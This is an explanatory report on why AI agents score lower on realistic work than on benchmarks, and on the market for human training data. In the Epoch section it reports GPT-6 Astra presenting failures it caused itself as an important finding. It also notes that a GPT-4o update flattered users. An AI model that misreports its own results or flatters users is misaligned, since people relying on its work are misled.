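Most experiments with missing information come from programming, because a program can check the result even when the request was incomplete. They usually start from SWE-bench Verified, which gives an agent a codebase and a description of a change. The agent makes the change, and its code must then pass a fixed set of tests. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score rose from 4.4% in early work to 79.2% in December 2025 and 97% in September 2026, but in all of these tasks someone else had already worked out what the change should be.

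*Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses an underspecified version of the same tasks to test three abilities separately: noticing missing information, asking a useful question, and using the answer. The models were poor at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about an incomplete request, they got the information they needed, and their results improved by up to 74% over working alone.

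The 74% in *Ambig-SWE* is an improvement over the agents' results without asking questions. It doesn't show how close they came to their results with complete instructions. Suppose an assistant arranges 90 of 100 meetings correctly when the requests are complete, 50 when somebody has deleted details, and 80 when it has the shortened requests but may ask questions. Asking recovers 30 of the 40 meetings lost, or 75%, but the figure comparable to the paper's 74% is the 60% improvement from 50 to 80.

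Later experiments suggest that assistants can still do much worse when they have to ask for missing information. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on database tasks fell from 91% to 39% when it had to do so. It failed to notice what was missing, asked poor questions or misused the answers.

Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and developers now train models to ask clarifying questions. But some missing details are hard for even the most capable models to notice. The agents in AM-Bench seldom asked about a missing restriction, and an assistant could similarly fail to ask and book an 8 a.m. meeting for a user who hates early ones.

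The recovery figures may also be too high for real use, because in several of these experiments the answers came from simulated users, which tend to be more cooperative than people. A real user might answer "Which Sam?" with "you know, Sam", which wouldn't help the assistant.

### Would anyone accept the work?

A second way to isolate the gap is to have a different judge assess the same work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this with code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of its research, software project maintainers rejected half of these changes because of poor code quality or because they broke the project's conventions.

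If the same proportion held for a model that passes 97% of the tests, maintainers would accept about 48% of its work. That estimate is probably too low, since a model that passes more tests may also write cleaner code. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, but the benchmark had counted every AI-written change they rejected as a success.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on private code that the company licensed from other businesses, where a change might affect billing or tax. The agent has to work out each business's own ways of writing code. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%.

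Subtracting 38.8 from 97 doesn't reliably measure the gap, because the two tests differ in too many ways. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, whose code and solutions models may have seen in training. The private tasks may also be harder, and there are only ten of them. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts by eight set-ups, or eight per task for each set-up if it divided them evenly. An agent that always solved four tasks and never solved the other six would score 40%, and replacing one task could change that score by ten points.

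METR warns against reading too much into tidy tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and standards that a program can't score. METR's researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that agents' scores dropped substantially when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

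### The Remote Labor Index

Some researchers have instead started with work that a client once paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, mostly from people who work through the site Upwork. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed, and the work that a professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

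The researchers first tried grading with detailed rubrics. A design could satisfy every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, so they turned to an overall judgement. An evaluator compares the agent's work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators vote, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. (This is a different measure from the automation rate of a scheduling service.)

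The best agent at launch, Manus, managed 2.5%, or six projects. Their combined price was $1,720, or about $287 each, compared with a mean of $633 for the whole collection, which a few expensive projects pull well above the median. The scores have risen quickly since:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
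| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July. Import AI gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Center also improved the agents' tools, which may explain some of the increase. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, so the best score today would probably be higher.

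Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the original verdicts, but this is weak evidence that the judgements are reliable, because people agree easily when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. At Fable 5's pass rate, two evaluators passing work at random would agree only 73% of the time, so the agreement rate for newer agents would be a better test of reliability.

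The standard may also be higher than an ordinary client would require. Freelancers chose which past work to sell to the researchers, and most people would pick something they were proud of, so agents are probably being compared with professionals' better work.

Even a low automation rate can be useful if checking is quick. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so one person could review all 240 in about 46 hours. If Fable 5 finished 38 of them and each would have taken a freelancer the median time, the client would save 437 hours. The true saving would be smaller, because agents tend to succeed on the easier projects. A client would also take longer than the evaluators to spot a mistake, because the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare with.

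Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so the index leaves out the most important part of the work for an assistant that schedules meetings. They also made sure that each brief and its files were sufficient for the job, but the agents still failed. Of the work in the original study, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One typical failure, which no clarifying question would have prevented, was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

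Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index for Epoch AI along with GDPval and APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work. They expect scores on all three to rise as models become more useful. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that an agent could do the whole job. For example, a consultant usually needs several meetings to get the clear brief and files that such tasks provide at the start.

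### What the newest tests found

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure's fame has made it easy to misuse. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people who post the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the world's office staff.

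Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, which means it still fails half of the tasks of that length. That may be fine for a programmer who can run the tests and try again, but an assistant that got half of its invitations wrong would not be worth keeping.

METR doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks. A model with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, and a model with a true rate of 98% has a 13% chance. A flawless run of 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence about which model a customer has, although the second would make twice as many mistakes.

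Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update for METR included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

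Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, in five areas including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models' abilities. A careful employee might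 also set the limit too low, but would probably look into why so many answers were missing.

Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with far too much on it. Standards like this are rarely written down. A designer can see from a dozen charts that Epoch likes them simple, without needing a rule about how many labels are too many.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's index of general capability, which is built from many benchmarks. None met the standard for employees, so even the models that lead the index still can't take over these tasks.

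Two features of Epoch's design make that result look worse for the models. The models couldn't ask colleagues questions, as real new employees do. Epoch also removed a task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That is sensible if the aim is to find out what models still can't do. But if a test drops each task once a model has mastered it, models will keep failing the test as long as any difficult task remains, even if they have taken over most of the work.

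### Why do scores fall on real work?

Missing context is the best-supported explanation for the scheduling and programming results, because putting back the deleted details recovers much of the lost performance. It can't explain everything, since the freelance projects came with enough information to complete them, and GPT-6 Astra set its own word limit.

Another possibility is that developers have trained models too narrowly. Models may do well at whatever their developers have given them enough good practice in, whether or not a program can check the result. This would fit the improvement that Surge AI got from training a model in a simulated shop, which carried over to other groups' tests. A less plausible explanation is that models do well mainly where a program can check the result, because reinforcement learning works best there. Both METR and Epoch found models stronger on well-defined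 work than on work that needs judgement, but the few successes in the first round of the Remote Labor Index included sound effects, logos and advertisements, and no program can check whether a logo is good.

Weak graders account for some of the gap in software. If the automatic tests had checked everything maintainers care about, the original scores would have been lower and the gap smaller. Better tests would not by themselves make the assistant any better at the job, but they would make the scores more accurate and give developers something more accurate to train on.

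Businesses' slowness to adopt new tools may well partly explain why AI has had only a modest effect on the economy despite its benchmark scores, as people often suggest. But it doesn't explain why an agent fails after someone has given it the files and asked it to start. Epoch's experience also suggests that adoption can be quick once the work is good enough, since it has already partly automated making basic charts. Few employers follow AI as closely as Epoch does, though, and most would take longer to notice that the work had become good enough.

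The gap has closed or nearly closed for scheduling problems that include all the facts and for routine operations in common office software. It is narrowing for freelance projects with a complete brief, where successes rose from six to about 38 out of 240 in under a year. There is less evidence of progress on requests with missing details, partly because researchers have rarely repeated experiments on newer models.

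A company could use old requests to test how well an assistant arranges coffee meetings for its customers, but only up to the assistant's first message. After that, the invitee's replies in the archive respond to what a human assistant wrote, and the new assistant may have written something else. The company would learn more by letting the assistant draft real messages for a few weeks, having users approve each one, and recording how many they change and why. Users will still miss some mistakes. Someone in a hurry may approve an invitation to the wrong Sam, and the company won't find out until he arrives at the meeting.

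## Can AI do the trainers' work?

When a user corrects an email that an assistant drafted, the developer can use the correction to train the next version. The developer pays almost nothing for it because the user was going to make it anyway. Developers can also have AI models judge answers or write tasks and rubrics. Each of these methods replaces some paid work, yet Mercor and Handshake sold far more human data in 2026 than in 2025.

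### AI judges instead of human raters

Anthropic showed early on that a model could take over part of the raters' job. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to make an assistant less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. They worked in two stages:

1. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.
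2. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, as OpenAI had used its contractors' choices for InstructGPT.

The researchers used a list of 16 principles in place of human labels for harmful answers. But they still used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the assistant to be helpful, and they hired people to compare the finished models.

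AI judging has since become very cheap. *Autorubric*'s training run used 321 requests, each with about seven criteria. The model attempted every request eight times in each of five passes, producing about 12,800 replies. An AI judge then decided whether each reply met each criterion, making about 95,000 decisions for about $12 in total. A person who took a minute over each decision would need nearly 1,600 hours, which would cost $95,000 at $60 an hour.

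The quality of AI's work is often good enough too. On HealthBench and GDPval, automated graders agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Those averages can hide mistakes that the judge and the assistant share. Suppose an assistant misreads 10% of emails, such as the one about the Thursday pick-up. A judge that overlooks a random tenth of these mistakes will wrongly approve 1% of all replies. If the judge misreads the same emails as the assistant, it will wrongly approve 10%, and training will reinforce the mistakes. Judges and assistants have learned from much the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

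AI judges can also favour certain kinds of answer, as the one that marked down clarifying questions did. Even with a strong judge, training made Mahmoud and colleagues' model wordier and less accurate. Human raters have similar weaknesses, since models trained on people's preferences learned to flatter users.

A developer can limit the damage by paying people to recheck a sample. Rechecking 2% of the AI judge's decisions in *Autorubric* would take about 32 hours and cost $1,900. That is 160 times what the judge cost, but a fiftieth of the cost of having people do all the marking.

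### AI-written tasks and rubrics

AI models already generate the fictional companies and emails used in training environments. Writing rubrics is a harder test of whether AI can replace experts, because it requires anticipating how the work might go wrong.

*RUBAS* (2026), a study of training agents to behave safely, compared AI-written rubrics with versions that people had revised, on 200 training examples. The scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from the human-revised ones by 0.115 on the researchers' measure. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, the scores differed from each other by 0.120. Using the AI's version therefore changed the scores about as much as asking the AI to try again. (If people started from an AI's draft, as "revised" suggests, some of this similarity is unsurprising.)

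The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which can matter a lot in training because GRPO learns nothing from a criterion that every reply passes.

In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a five-point scale. AI-written rubrics scored 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for those designed by experts and 1.6 for a generic list. The AI mainly missed unusual situations, such as a website that asks visitors to prove they are human. In scheduling, the equivalent might be Sam's assistant taking over the conversation halfway through. A model that leaves this situation out of the rubric will probably leave it out of the practice tasks too.

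The AI-written rubrics were still useful for training. After 3,000 training steps, an agent trained on *AdaRubric*'s best version completed 27.4% of a set of web tasks, while one trained on GPT-4's overall marks completed 18.7%.

A developer can also extract criteria from work that experts have already done. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a program that looks for criteria on which expert writing scores higher than a model's. The researchers kept revising the criteria until they could find no clear gap between the expert writing and the model's, then trained the model on the resulting rubrics. The model's academic writing, stories and Wikipedia sections improved by a large margin.

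When the gap disappears, though, it may mean that the model writes like an expert, or only that the program can no longer detect the difference. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't fully capture expert quality. They advise basing the standard on something outside the systems being tested, in this case human writing. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that the quality of an AI-written rubric depended on the reference answer behind it. Both methods save experts from writing criteria, but they still depend on someone having already done the task well.

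Published articles contain plenty of examples of good writing, but examples of someone handling a vague request well are mostly in private inboxes. This is one reason developers want data from ordinary use.

### Data from ordinary use

Suppose an assistant drafts a reply to Sam saying "Thursday at nine works", and the user changes nine to eleven before sending it. The edit gives the developer a preference comparison between two versions of the message, made by the person whose opinion matters most. A hired trainer could only guess what that person wanted.

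Like other comparisons, a user's edit to a draft doesn't include the reason for it. A user who moves a meeting to later in the day may dislike early meetings or may have remembered a dentist appointment. An unchanged draft is ambiguous too, because people in a hurry approve things they haven't read.

Programming tools collect large amounts of this data because programmers accept or correct suggestions all day. According to *Feeding the machine*, the company behind the coding tool Cursor noted that its users produce the kind of data that AI developers pay for. OpenAI and xAI were reportedly interested in buying it.

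Training on feedback from ordinary users can also make a model behave worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Privacy is the other difficulty. The user may have agreed to let a developer train on their emails, but Sam, whose replies are in the same thread, probably hasn't. Employees may have little choice when their employer collects the data. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta began capturing employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots in April 2026 to teach agents how people use computers at work. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews, but about 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. In August, Elon Musk told staff at SpaceX, which had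 merged with xAI, that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of the company's information, including their work.

SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from failed start-ups to train Grok, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). European law limits such sales, because a bankrupt company can't sell rights it never had over personal data. An old scheduling company's archive would be excellent training material for requests like arranging coffee with Sam, but half the messages would come from people who were never its customers.

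### Did demand for trainers fall?

xAI's dismissals in September 2025 looked at first like evidence that AI was replacing trainers. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), citing Business Insider, put the number at 500 or more. But xAI's email to staff, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), blamed a change of focus and said the company no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day, xAI announced that it would "immediately" increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

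xAI did go on to recruit specialists. By March 2026 it was looking for people who could teach Grok about distressed investing and leveraged loans, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). That month it also laid off more people, including some outside the training staff. In June it paused hiring specialists. Bloomberg's sources said that the personnel department couldn't keep up with the applications and that the pause was not expected to be permanent, according to Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026).

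A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that included "hundreds of experts". If xAI had kept its promise to increase its specialists tenfold, it must have started with fewer than 100. The company moved from general to specialised trainers, but nothing in these reports indicates that software took over the generalists' work.

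The market for microtasks shrank more visibly. Amazon (2026) closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September, after almost 21 years. Its workers had labelled data, transcribed recordings and answered surveys for a few cents a task. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* notes that the company gave no reason beyond "an assessment". Two other Amazon services for human labelling and review stopped accepting new customers in July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

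Current models can do many of these tasks, so automation probably contributed to the end of Amazon's MTurk. Krista Pawloski, who began tagging photographs on the site in 2008 and later worked there full-time, also blames competition. She writes in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times, that Amazon had been pulling back for years while rivals such as Outlier, Mercor and Prolific took its business.

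Vendors of expert work grew quickly. Mercor had passed its 2025 revenue by mid-2026 and expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子. The Information put Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

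The type of work also changed. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain cases, although people still write most of the difficult tasks in them.

It is harder to tell whether trainers' pay rose. AITraining.jobs collects thousands of advertised rates, but its rate card covers only the latest 28 days. Mercor's gross margin rose in 2026, so a smaller share of its revenue went to trainers and other direct costs. Hourly rates could still have risen if Mercor charged more or recruited more specialists.

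### Two forecasts

Many AI developers expect models' general ability to make commissioned human data unnecessary. They reason that a model that has learned mathematics and accounting should be able to fill in a tax return without training on thousands of rubrics about tax law. On this view, each new field will need less human data than the last, until developers need no people to produce it.

Daniel Kang, the computer scientist who compared the costs of human data and computing, thinks developers are instead spending more on data as their models improve, and that much of the progress comes from datasets made for particular uses. If this continues, he predicts, good human data in each field will become the main bottleneck, and companies will have to buy more whenever they automate a new task or change how they work. Mercor's Brendan Foody agrees, and told The Verge that reinforcement learning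 has "a limited generalization radius".

willdepue puts numbers on this forecast: more than $100 billion a year by 2030, compared with about $7 billion now. Spending would have to almost double every year. In his view, data becomes more valuable as models improve, because the last 1% of a job can be the difference between a system that helps an employee and one that does the whole job. He also expects data companies to be among the last to lose their business to AI, since a model that no longer needs data could replace nearly everyone else.

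Vendors' growth in 2026 fits Kang's forecast better, and anyone who expected demand to fall by now was wrong. But spending can rise even if each task needs less human data than before. Suppose models' general ability cuts the cost of data for one occupation from $10 million to $5 million. If developers also cover 40 occupations instead of 10, their spending still doubles, from $100 million to $200 million.

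How well skills transfer between fields is more informative. Results from Surge AI's simulated shop support the first forecast, because training there improved the model's scores on other groups' tests. But those tests also involved customer service or operating software, so they don't show that the same training would help with law or medicine. Epoch AI's trial supports the second forecast, because even the leading models fell short of the standard for employees.

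Mathematics and computer security could support either forecast. willdepue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's lead in computer security to focused data collection. But focused collection does not necessarily require hiring many mathematicians or security experts, because software can check many of the answers and models can generate many of the tasks.

The most useful evidence would be how much human data a developer needed to reach the same standard in each new field, but developers keep these figures secret. Kang suspects that they say little about their spending on data because the spending undercuts what they tell investors about general intelligence. Data vendors have the opposite incentive. The head of Turing, a staffing agency that now sells training data, predicts that data annotator will become the most common job on the planet.

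### What nobody has written down

Neither forecast fully accounts for the example of coffee with Sam. Expert trainers can teach a model to search old emails, notice that there are three Sams and ask a sensible question, and a more capable model may learn to do this from fewer examples. But neither the model nor a trainer hired through Mercor knows which place this user means by "the usual place".

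Only the user, their colleagues or their records can supply that information, and some of it accumulates slowly. If an assistant needs ten examples to learn how someone likes a certain kind of meeting arranged, it will take ten weeks to learn this for a weekly coffee and two and a half years for a quarterly board dinner. By then, the board may have a new chair. Other users' data won't help much, because their boards like different restaurants.

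Workplaces have the same problem on a larger scale. willdepue calls unpublished knowledge and undocumented procedures the "dark matter" of the internet, and wants developers to collect far more of both. A reader replied to his post that companies have good reason to refuse, because this knowledge gives them an advantage over competitors. The reader would prefer models that learn as they work inside a company's own systems and send nothing back to the developer.

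Even with full access to the records, a model would have to resolve conflicts that colleagues settle with tact. For example, the user may want to meet in the morning, while Sam prefers afternoons and the user's boss wants nobody out of the office on Thursdays. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and handles conflicting values badly. A rubric could weight each person's wishes, but the right weights depend on things like how much the user needs a favour from Sam that month.

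Companies can collect this knowledge through customer support, as Mercor does. Foody says that when the company's AI agent can't handle a request, an employee answers it and then updates the agent's rubrics so it can handle similar requests in future. These employees know Mercor's customers, and they now write rubrics as part of an ordinary support job.
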